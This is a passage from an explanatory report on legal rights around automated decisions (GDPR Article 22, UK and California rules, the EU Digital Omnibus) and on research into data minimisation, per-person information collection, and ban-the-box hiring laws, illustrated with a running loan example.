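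The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights group sent the complaints to the French authority, and the Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

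An earlier Dutch case gives a better idea of what a human should have done. Turki describes how four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard these drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

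A proper review would therefore have included asking the driver. Suppose the software flags a man for fraud because he keeps taking longer routes than the map suggests. He may be overcharging passengers, or a bridge may be closed. The trip records look the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to ask him or check for roadworks. Low ratings need a similar inquiry, since a passenger may give one star because of the driver's rudeness, the traffic or the driver's accent. Uber can reasonably reply that it has to stop suspected fraud quickly, but that is a much better argument for a short suspension than for closing an account over ratings that have built up over months.

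### Britain, California and the Digital Omnibus

The UK has moved away from the prohibition. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except when they use special category data. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the loan, but it must still tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards keep the part of Article 22 that would most help the tenant with the broken heating, though they do less for people who never find out that they have grounds to object.

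California had no general duties of this kind until its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. Companies must notify people before using it and let them opt out, but in many cases they can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Without the opt-out, a person can challenge an automated decision only after it has been made.

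The EU is still negotiating the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the changes, identifies two changes to Article 22. The article would permit automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. It would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

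The looser test of necessity would probably have more effect than the permission. Almost any lender could say that its software is necessary for making loans if the availability of a loan officer no longer counts against the lender. The permission would keep contract, law and explicit consent as the grounds for automating, though its wording might matter at the margins because EU courts usually interpret exceptions to a protective rule narrowly.

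Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to past workplace disputes. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case against the drivers it flagged for fraud, since it could have argued that automated detection was necessary for its contracts with them. The drivers could still have demanded a hearing under the safeguards. But Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec also warn that the proposal would give companies more grounds to refuse requests for personal data, for instance when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Workers often depend on such requests to find out how software treated them, so the two changes together could weaken the right to contest more than either would alone.

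Member states initially resisted the Commission's approach. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By June, part of the proposal had returned. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate, describes Article 22 in a recital as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The same recital accepts the Commission's view of necessity, under which the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one.

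*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last round of changes concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies. The June compromise on Article 22 may therefore have survived, though coverage of the October agreement has focused on cookies and AI training.

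The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from two parliamentary committees. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, so this draft is a weak guide to the outcome. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

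### Binns and Huq on human judgment

Most of these reforms treat human review as a safeguard against mistakes. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) instead treats it as a way to serve individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalizing from them. He distinguishes this from consistency and nondiscrimination. A model learns only by generalizing from earlier cases, so more features or better data cannot make it deliver individual justice. Binns concludes that only human judgment can serve this purpose.

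Human reviewers also generalize, which is a difficulty for Binns's argument. A loan officer who believes a tenant when she says she withheld rent over a broken heater relies on what he knows of tenants, landlords and forged letters, much as Hinsch would expect. That knowledge helps him judge whether her letters are genuine, but it does not settle whether withholding rent for that reason should count against her as a failure to pay. Binns's argument is stronger on this evaluative question than on the factual one.

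Language models can now draft a sensible view of what counts as an excuse, so anyone defending human judgment also has to explain why a person should be accountable for that decision.

Binns himself raises two problems for human review. One is reconciling individual justice with the other kinds of justice. An officer who makes an exception for a tenant with a well-written letter treats her better than a tenant in the same circumstances who writes badly. The other is that organisations may apply human judgment unevenly. In the loan example, the lender refuses 160 people from group A and 240 from group B. If half of those refused in group A ask for a review but only a quarter in group B do, the reviewers hear 80 people from group A and 60 from group B, although group B has more refusals. Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception would reduce this problem by making the decision-maker look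 for unusual cases, whereas under Article 22 the person mostly has to ask for a review.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that a general right to a human decision is justified. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for one in decisions by the state:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
- people have an interest in taking part and offering reasons;
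- machine decisions might lack individual attention or proper reasoning;
- automation might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

Huq finds that none of these supports the right in general. He also thinks the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people design the systems and choose how to use them. For example, the lender's 15% cutoff is a human decision that affects all 1,000 applicants. He thinks the useful question is when people take part.

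His examples show why he is cautious. In 2018, after residents pressed for human decisions, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city then found bad pipes at a far lower rate. Catherine Taylor, by contrast, was turned down for a job because of another woman's criminal charge. She also lost federal housing assistance because of an automated check, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official investigated. Her case supports human review, but also better software.

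Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgment and those where nothing measurable captures what matters, such as evaluating employees whose performance has no good indicator. Elsewhere, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that incorporates due process, privacy and equality.

Those additions have to provide most of the protection. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people with a score of 20% default. The lender's original score, based only on the district, passes that test perfectly but leads the lender to refuse all 800 good payers. Due process might then require a way for applicants to supply the missing facts, which would restore much of the hearing. If deciding whether the tenant's excuse should count is a moral judgment, Huq's own limits would leave it to a person. He and Binns disagree less about the tenant's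 case than about the thousands of routine cases in which nobody offers an excuse.

### What people think algorithms overlook

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) also tested whether people feel that algorithms miss what is particular about them, in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They asked people to judge imagined automated decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. Nineteen people took part in a laboratory study, and 325 and 65 in two online experiments. Some objected to basing an important decision on past data at all. The researchers also varied how the decisions were explained. The type of explanation mattered mainly when participants saw several types. They then tended to rate a comparison with a similar earlier customer as less fair than the alternatives, although it arguably shows most openly how such models work.

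In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. The students read that a doctor and a computer were equally accurate, but 40% signed up when a doctor would carry out the assessment and only 26% when a computer would. Further experiments linked this reluctance to a worry that a computer would neglect a patient's unique characteristics. People who considered themselves more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the computer's care as personalized, or when the computer only advised a doctor.

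In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied decisions about employees through four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomized experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People considered decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made the same ones. They assumed that the algorithm had ignored context and qualities that are hard to measure. Because the decisions were identical, the experiments measure what people believe an algorithm overlooks, which may differ from what it actually overlooks.

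*Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), a later set of ten studies by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, appears to weaken the case for human review as a way of comforting people. Participants were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a human, but the gap was smaller for rejections, which they found easy to blame on something outside themselves whether a human or an algorithm had made the decision. Article 22 matters most to people after a rejection, so they may care less about who refused them than about whether they can get the refusal changed. All four papers predate the widespread use of conversational AI, which may have changed what people expect software to understand.

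The medical experiments also suggest a risk. If calling a system personalized is enough to remove people's reluctance, a lender could reassure applicants by relabelling its score or having an employee sign the refusals, without learning anything new about them.

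## The case for asking each person only what their decision needs

Most organisations give every applicant the same form, and some researchers think this causes much of the conflict between accuracy and privacy. A long form takes facts from people whose cases were already clear, while a short one leaves the organisation guessing about everyone else. Under per-person collection, the organisation instead asks for further facts only from people whose decision is still in doubt. In *Mousse*, the CJEU favoured this approach over SNCF Connect's question about customers' titles.

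In the loan example, the rent records were enough for the lender to accept the 600 applicants with a 5% risk of default. The lender refused the other 400, whose risk was 42.5%, although 230 of them would have repaid. Suppose it now asks those 400 whether a hospital stay caused their arrears. One hundred say yes, and 10 of them would default, a risk of 10%. Of the 300 who say no, 160 would default, a risk of 53.3%. The lender's cutoff is 15%, so it accepts the 100 and refuses the 300.

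| What the lender asks for | Loans granted | Granted, then default | Refused, would repay | People asked about their health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District and rent record | 600 | 30 | 230 | 0 |
| Also a hospital question for the 400 | 700 | 40 | 140 | 400 |
| Also a hospital question for everyone | 700 | 40 | 140 | 1,000 |

Wrongful refusals fall from 230 to 140, and 600 people reveal nothing about their health. Asking everyone would not change any of these decisions, as long as no answer could push a tenant with a clean record above 15%. The lender also gains if each question costs less than about 0.08 units, because the 100 extra loans earn about 33 units.

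However, 300 people answer a question about their health and still get no loan, and 140 of them would have repaid. One of these is the tenant who withheld rent over the broken heating. Her truthful answer that she was not in hospital raises her estimated risk from 42.5% to 53.3%.

Because applicants could lie, the lender would also want proof. A letter confirming the dates of the stay, without a diagnosis, would be enough. The stricter rules on health data would still apply.

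### Ask, update, stop

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They compare it to the way a hospital examines a new patient. Staff measure vital signs, order tests and consult specialists, but only until they are sure enough of the diagnosis. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a low and a high probability at which the system will stop.
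2. The system estimates the probability of the outcome from the facts it has.
3. If the estimate has reached either threshold, the system makes the decision.
4. Otherwise it asks for one more fact and returns to step 2, unless no facts remain or new ones have stopped making the estimate much more certain.

Suppose the lender stops asking questions once an applicant's estimated risk of default is 10% or below, or 50% or above. Everyone starts at 20%, so it asks all 1,000 applicants for their rent records. The 600 with clean records drop to 5% and get their loans. The other 400 rise to 42.5%, so the lender asks them about hospital stays. Their answers lower 100 people to 10% and raise 300 to 53.3%, and the lender decides all 400 cases.

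The thresholds determine how much the lender asks as well as how many mistakes it makes. If the high threshold were 40%, the lender would refuse all 400 after seeing their rent records. If the threshold were 60%, the lender would keep questioning the 300, perhaps about their savings.

The system can collect the same facts from everyone in the same order, starting with the most informative, or choose each person's next fact separately, picking the one expected to change that person's estimate most. Either way, the model has to work with incomplete files. Noriega-Campero and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When a branch depends on a missing fact, the system follows both paths and combines the results.

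### Asking questions instead of drawing lots

Noriega-Campero and colleagues designed active fairness to replace methods that equalise error rates by making some decisions at random. In the loan example, the lender, using rent records, refused 22% of the good payers in group A and 36% of those in group B. It could equalise these rates by refusing about 18% of group A's clean-record applicants by lot, but this would harm group A without helping anyone in group B. It would also waste information the lender already has, and chance would decide which of these applicants lost their loans, because the lottery ignores how doubtful each case is.

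The hospital question narrows the same gap by reducing mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 100 people who say yes are in group A and 60 are in group B, with a 10% risk in each. The lender would then refuse 13% of group A's good payers and 22% of group B's. It would refuse fewer good payers in both groups, but a gap would remain.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested their method on four public datasets.

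| Dataset | Size | Facts available | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican poverty | 70,305 households | 183 | Household is poor | Urban and rural; young and old families |
| Adult income | About 49,000 people | 14 | Income above $50,000 | White and non-white |
| German credit | 1,000 people | 24 | Person is creditworthy | Above and below average age |
| Heart health | 906 people | 17 | Person has a heart condition | Above and below average age |

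They first tried a simpler version that sets the number of facts per person separately for each group. On the Mexican and income data, they aimed to keep scores calibrated while equalising one kind of error between groups. For the same average number of facts per person, this version made fewer errors in both groups than random correction did.

The second aim was to equalise both false positives and false negatives. No version could do this on the income data, because the error rates achievable for the two groups did not overlap. On the other three datasets, both active versions mostly beat random correction when the number of facts was limited. Choosing the number of facts for each person tended to work better than choosing it for each group.

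These results show that asking selectively is an efficient way to use a limited number of questions. They are less informative about a decision-maker that can obtain every fact without such a limit. The tests also weighted every fact equally, so revealing a heart test result counted no more than revealing one's age.

Equalizing error rates may still reduce accuracy. In the Mexican data, urban households were easier to classify than rural ones. A system can bring their error rates together by asking urban households fewer questions, but this may produce mistakes that another question would have prevented.

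### When an answer could change the decision

A system that keeps asking until it is confident may ask questions that cannot affect the outcome. The hospital question is useful because one answer takes an applicant from 42.5% to 10%, below the lender's cutoff of 15%. If the best possible answer took her only to 30%, the lender would learn about her health and refuse her anyway.

Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, choose whom to screen based on whether the result could change who gets a loan. They fund screening and loans from the same budget, so each screening leaves less money to lend.

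In one example, a public-minded lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400 and each check costs $50. Lending to any of the five applicants with good credit histories brings an expected social benefit of $750. Loans to the other eight, who have no formal credit history, bring an average benefit of $500. Checks would show which of these eight loans would bring $1,000 and which would bring nothing, and the two outcomes are equally likely for each applicant.

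Without checks, the lender lends to the five people with credit histories, for a total benefit of $3,750. If it checks the other eight applicants for $400, it can expect to find four good candidates and lend to them with the remaining $1,600. The expected benefit rises to $4,000, but the five people with good histories get no loans.

### The fewest facts that settle a decision

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, ask how little a person has to disclose for a model to reach the decision it would have reached with the full file. They divide the facts into public ones, which the organisation already has, and sensitive ones. The sensitive facts a person has revealed form a "core feature set" if, for some decision ỹ,

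Pr(f(X_U, x_R) = ỹ) ≥ 1 − δ

The function f is the model, x_R is the revealed facts and X_U is the unknown ones. The model also uses the public facts. The condition is met when the decision would be ỹ with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the missing facts were known. If δ is 0, no missing fact can change the decision.

Their loan example uses the formula

score = job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

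The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0. It codes each fact as a number from −1 to 1 and already knows the applicant's job. Applicant A has a job value of 1. Even the worst location and income would leave A's score at 0, so the lender can approve A without asking about either.

Applicant B has a job value of −0.9, and B's final score could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. The lender asks for B's location, which is 1. This brings the score to −1.4 before income. Income can add at most 0.5, so the lender refuses B without learning it.

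The system uses what it already knows to predict the likely answers to each question, then asks the one that should leave the least doubt about the model's decision. After each answer, it checks whether the person has revealed enough for that decision. For a formula like the one above, it only has to calculate the best and worst possible scores. For a neural network, it has to use an approximate test that tries many possible values for the missing facts.

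On a public credit dataset, many people needed to reveal no sensitive facts, and most needed to reveal no more than two. Across several datasets, Tran and Fioretto found that people might disclose as little as 10% of their sensitive information with no loss of accuracy. In tests with neural networks and a δ of up to 0.1, disclosing 5% left accuracy almost unchanged.

These percentages count only the facts labelled sensitive. In the main comparisons, Tran and Fioretto chose those facts at random and treated the rest as already known, so the savings might differ for facts that people want to keep private. The average accuracy also doesn't show changes in individual decisions. With δ at 0.1, a person can face up to a 10% chance that full disclosure would have led to a different decision.

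The method also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model has no input for broken heating, the lender will never ask about it, so the tenant would disclose very little and still be refused. One remedy is to stop asking questions early only when approving people. Before refusing anyone, the lender could ask an open question about what caused the arrears, though the tenant might then reveal more than any fixed question would have required.

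### The data behind the questions

The lender can skip the health question for 600 applicants only because it already knows how hospital stays relate to repayment, which it must have learned from other people. Noriega-Campero and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs complete files for training. Cai and colleagues suggest screening a small random sample of applicants to learn what a check is likely to reveal. But the lender would also need to know whether people with hospital stays repaid, which it cannot observe if it has always refused them loans.

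Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, try to reduce this training data. They treat the file of past cases as a grid with one row per person and one column per fact, and blank out as many cells as possible. A model trained on what remains may perform only slightly worse on the original data:

minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ̂) − J(θ̇) ≤ α

B marks which cells to keep, and ‖B‖₁ is the number kept. J is the model's average error, θ̂ is the model trained on the reduced grid, and θ̇ is the model trained on the full one. The developer chooses α, the largest acceptable increase in error. Solving this exactly is impractical because it requires training a new model for each possible pattern of blanks, so Ganesh and colleagues used approximate methods.

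In an experiment with bank marketing records, 18.75% of the cells were enough to limit the drop in accuracy to 2%, and 6.25% were enough to limit it to 5%. The selected cells differed from person to person and from run to run. In five runs that each kept a quarter of the data, no two selections overlapped by more than about 26%. This complicates the legal requirement to keep only what is necessary, because very different selections can serve the purpose equally well.

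Removing cells protected people less than one might expect. In a dataset of handwritten digits, an attacker who had the original images could match them to the reduced records almost every time, even with about 80% of the data gone. An attacker could also estimate some missing values from the remaining ones. When Ganesh and colleagues chose which cells to remove with these risks in mind, they more than halved the risk of matching for the same loss of accuracy.

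Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of technical methods for data minimization, why it matters when data is reduced. A lender that collects complete files and later deletes most of them gives applicants some protection against a future leak, but none against the lender itself. A fact that never leaves the applicant is safer at every later stage. The hospital question therefore protects the 600 better than the method of Ganesh and colleagues protects people in a training file, because their method requires the organisation to hold the whole file before deciding which cells to remove.

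Staab and colleagues also call the number of facts disclosed a naive measure of privacy, because one fact can reveal others. They describe tests that instead measure how well an attacker can reconstruct missing facts or identify a person. Even these tests don't measure how much people mind a disclosure. Many tenants would rather share a rent record than a hospital stay, though each counts as one fact.

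### Equal accuracy and equal disclosure

Per-person collection treats people unequally in one obvious way, because some have to reveal more than others. Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi (2020), in *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs*, show that this can be unavoidable. They consider three requirements:

- the system is equally accurate for everyone;
- everyone reveals the same facts, or facts with the same total privacy cost;
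- nobody reveals more than their own prediction needs.

They prove that even the best possible classifier cannot always meet all three, unless it asks nobody anything. Their proof uses four people and two abstract features. Suppose the four people are loan applicants, and the features are months of rent arrears and months of savings.

| Applicant | Arrears | Savings | Outcome | Accuracy from arrears alone | Accuracy from savings alone |
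|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | Repays | 100% | 67% |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | Repays | 100% | 67% |
| Cara | 3 | 0 | Defaults | 50% | 67% |
| Dev | 3 | 2 | Repays | 50% | 100% |

Accuracy here is the chance that the best guess is right for people who share the same revealed facts. Cara and Dev are both three months in arrears, but only one of them repays, so a lender who knows only about the arrears has a 50% chance of being right about either. With both facts, the lender is right about everyone.

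If the lender must ask everyone the same questions and be equally accurate, it has to ask all four about both their arrears and their savings. But Ann and Ben needed to reveal only their arrears, and Dev only his savings. If each person reveals only what is needed, Cara has to reveal both facts, twice as much as the others. In practice Dev may also have to reveal both, because a lender that starts with arrears cannot know that his savings alone would have been enough.

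Rastegarpanah and colleagues found the same conflict in all 18 real datasets they tested. However, their condition requires exactly equal accuracy for every individual, which real systems rarely achieve. The result does not show how much more people would have to disclose to make accuracy roughly equal.

People who favor asking everyone the same questions argue mainly that it gives applicants an equal opportunity. If a lender asks Alice and Bob different questions, Alice may wonder whether she would have gotten the loan if she had been asked Bob's. Employers use structured interviews, with the same questions for every candidate, partly for this reason. The 600 approved loan applicants have no such complaint, since another question could not have helped them. The tenant with the broken heating does have this complaint, because the lender asked about hospital stays and never about repairs.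 This is a reason to give every applicant a fair chance to supply helpful facts, but not to require the same facts from everyone.

### Who loses when data is cut

Setting the same limit on data for everyone can also be unfair. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) tested such limits on film recommendations for about 2,500 people. One method predicted a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Its typical error was 0.915 stars with everyone's full history, 0.963 with 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, and 1.062 with one rating.

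Recommendation quality fell modestly on average, but it fell far more for some users than for others. Biega and colleagues distinguish between keeping quality high on average and keeping it high for each user. A company could keep average quality high while giving people with unusual tastes much worse recommendations.

In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) let the amount of data vary between people. For each user, they look for the smallest part of the history that preserves a chosen share of the recommendation quality achieved with the full history. One of their methods starts with the full history and repeatedly removes the item that matters least, stopping when any further removal would lower quality below the chosen level.

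Leysen and colleagues found that large reductions in data were often possible, especially for people with long histories. Other users were harder to serve with less data, probably because their tastes were more complex. The results also depended on the recommendation model and the quality target, so they doubt that a universal standard of necessity would work. A weakness of their own standard is that someone whose full history produced poor recommendations is guaranteed only a share of that poor quality.

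A poor film recommendation does little harm, but a similar limit on what lenders can ask could keep people from getting loans. If a regulator allowed one question per applicant, the rent record would be enough for 600 people, but lenders would refuse the 90 good payers who fell behind on rent because of hospital stays.

### Extra questions for people already watched

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object that data collection is often a form of surveillance. American authorities and institutions have long watched Black activists, Muslims, immigrants and transgender people more closely than most others. If a model has the least information about these groups, active fairness may require them to give up even more privacy to make its errors equal across groups. More privileged people get accurate decisions without this extra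 loss of privacy.

In the loan example, the lender asks 48% of group B (240 of 500 people) about their health, but only 32% of group A. It never looks at ethnicity when it chooses whom to ask. Members of group B are asked more often because fewer of them have clean rent records.

Cooper and Abrams add that the same question burdens some people more than others. A transgender applicant may risk discrimination by answering a question about gender that most applicants would answer without hesitation. They criticise earlier work for assuming that disclosing a given fact burdens everyone equally. But to set a separate burden for each person, a system would first need to know who is transgender. Treating the gender question as a high burden for everyone would avoid this problem.

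The objection is strongest when an organisation collects data without involving the person. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (Fong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies buy whichever new fact most improves predictions for the group that the model ranks least accurately. For loans, it suggests work history, college major, spending habits and social network data, which companies could get from data brokers. This may make predictions more equal, but applicants might never learn what the lender had bought, whereas if the lender asked them directly, they would at least know what information it wanted.

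A defender of per-person collection can also argue that people benefit from the questions. If 60 members of group B have hospital stays that explain their arrears, 54 more of its good payers get loans. Cai and colleagues found a similar benefit in the German credit data when they treated people who did not own their homes as the group to help. They required that loans to this group produce at least $50,000 of social benefit. Selective checks raised the total benefit across all applicants from $102,000 to $119,000. The lender in this simulation initially knew only the group's average creditworthiness, so there was a lot to learn from the checks.

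Even so, 180 of the 240 people questioned in group B would answer and still be refused. Asking everyone would spare none of them. It would spread the burden more evenly, and influential people might object sooner to a question they had to answer themselves, but 600 more people would lose some privacy for no direct benefit.

Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers treat surveillance as a constraint and ask how much of it greater fairness can justify. The answer might be none, or only enough to collect a small set of high-quality facts. A lender could apply this by limiting the number of questions it asks and testing the least intrusive ones first.

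Whether it is fair to ask some people for more data also depends on the setting. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, considers collecting extra data from disadvantaged groups almost certainly unfair in mortgage lending, but perhaps tolerable in healthcare. The loan example gives some reason to doubt the judgment about mortgages, because the people questioned would otherwise be refused. The objection is harder to answer in a search for welfare fraud, where the extra questions go to people who would otherwise have been left alone.

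### What a question gives away

A request for more information also reveals something about the person asked. In the loan example, only people without clean rent records are asked the hospital question. A partner or colleague who sees the question on an applicant's phone can work out that she has been behind with her rent. A long wait for a decision may reveal the same thing if other applicants get their loans in a minute.

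The lender's own records create a similar problem. Even if the lender deletes every rent record and hospital answer, a log showing who received the second question still identifies the 400. To protect them, the lender has to delete the log too, though an auditor may need it to check whether the questions go mainly to one ethnic group.

The lender could hide who was in doubt by also asking some of the other 600, chosen at random. If it asked 100 of them, someone who saw that an applicant had been asked could be only 80% sure that the applicant lacked a clean record. Reducing this to 50% would mean asking 400 people whose answers the lender did not need. The lender could instead invite everyone to explain any problems in their rent record. The invitation would then reveal nothing, although the lender might still draw conclusions from a blank answer.

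## Does hiding facts push decisions back to group averages?

An employer who cannot see an applicant's criminal record still has to decide whether to call him back. Strahilevitz predicted that such employers would guess at the record from traits such as race, which would hurt applicants with clean records. American hiring laws and admissions policies have since removed particular facts from many applicants' files, and economists have used these changes to test the prediction.

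### Ban the box

Many American job applications include a box that applicants must tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws make employers remove it and ask about convictions later, in some places only after a conditional offer. Supporters hope that applicants with records will at least get an interview. They often present the laws as a way to raise employment among Black men, who are more likely than white men to have convictions.

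For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws restricting questions about criminal records on job applications took effect there in 2015. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. At employers that asked about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%.

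An earlier version, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gives the callback rates at employers that removed the box. The rates after the law took effect are averages for each race, because employers could no longer tell who had a conviction.

| Applicant | Called back before the law | Called back after the law |
|---|---|---|
| White, no conviction | 13.8% | 15.0% |
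| White, conviction | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Black, no conviction | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| Black, conviction | 8.4% | 11.0% |

White men with convictions gained the most. Employers seem to have assumed that white applicants had clean records and that Black applicants might not. Callback rates also vary with the season, so Agan and Starr subtracted the changes at employers whose forms the laws did not affect. After this adjustment, callback rates fell by about two percentage points for Black applicants and rose by about two for white applicants.

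Before and after the laws, employers gave no significant weight to whether an applicant had a GED, a certificate for people who did not finish high school, even though this gave them their most informative group average. In a national survey of young men without college degrees, 43% of those with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a high school diploma. The difference by race was much smaller, at 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of white men. Agan and Starr conclude that employers probably relied on an exaggerated impression of racial differences.

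The experiment measured callbacks because fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews or start work. Half of the applicants of each race had a conviction, a larger share than in reality. With the survey's shares and the unadjusted rates in the table, the callback rate would fall from 11.4% to 11.0% for Black men and rise from 12.6% to 15.0% for white men. The seasonal adjustment would make the drop for Black men larger.

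### From callbacks to jobs

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, studied actual employment. They used 503,419 responses to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, from men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree between 2004 and 2014. They compared changes in employment in areas that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes in areas that did not. The laws appeared to reduce employment among the Black men in this group by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. The estimated fall for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, but this estimate was less certain.

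Some of the details suggest that employers were guessing. The fall in employment for Black men was smaller where Black people made up more of the population, and larger when unemployment was high and employers could more easily turn away a whole group. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job. But the survey does not record convictions, so the 3.4-point figure covers both men whom the laws should help and men whom they might hurt.

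Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The corrections barely changed the result from the Current Population Survey. But the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect, and the difference between the two surveys was statistically significant. Burton and Wasser could not explain the difference by who took part or how the surveys weighted the answers.

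Doleac and Hansen had warned against comparing American Community Survey results from before and after 2008, when the survey changed its employment question. Using only the later years, they too had found a significant fall in employment for Black men. When the laws are coded correctly, the larger survey no longer supports their findings.

In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. The table shows estimates for Black men aged 25 to 34 without degrees, all from the Current Population Survey. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

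| Study | Period | Change in employment (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doleac and Hansen | 2004–2014 | −3.4 | −6.3 to −0.5 |
| Kaestner and Wang | 2004–2014 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Kaestner and Wang | 2014–2019 | +2.5 | −1.4 to +6.4 |
| Kaestner and Wang | 2004–2019 | −2.1 | −4.6 to +0.4 |

Kaestner and Wang suspect that the early fall was spurious. It came mostly from laws that applied only to state government jobs, which seemed to cut Black men's employment by 10 percentage points even though only about 2% of the sample held such jobs. These laws had almost no effect where state jobs were common. They also tested whether the laws appeared to change disability rates, which the laws should not affect. Ten of 45 estimates were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Such comparisons may therefore pick up differences between places that are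 unrelated to the laws.

However, their own result does not show that the laws are harmless. The interval for the whole period includes both no effect and the fall that Doleac and Hansen reported. Weak compliance could also hide an effect. Fewer than 5% of the employers in the callback experiment kept the box, but Kaestner and Wang cite a survey in which 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis area asked about criminal records despite the law.

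Kaestner and Wang count seven studies of employment, including their own. Two found gains, three found no effect and two found losses. The studies disagree partly because they looked at different people. One of the two positive studies found that young adults with convictions became four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job, which could be true even if Black men without convictions lost work. There is fairly strong evidence that employers guess when they choose whom to call, but only weak evidence that this lowers Black men's employment overall.

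Even if ban-the-box laws cause harm, it remains open whether the laws or the employers should change. In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I*, the law professor Noah Zatz objects that critics blame the laws for stereotyping done by employers. American law forbids employers to infer a criminal record from race, even when the statistics are correct. But this rule is hard to enforce, and until someone enforces it, Black applicants with clean records are harmed.

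### Credit reports

Several US states restrict employers' use of credit reports in hiring, partly because minority applicants have worse credit on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that these bans reduced Black job seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. The working-paper version adds that Black new hires became 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, which suggests that employers were also choosing less well.

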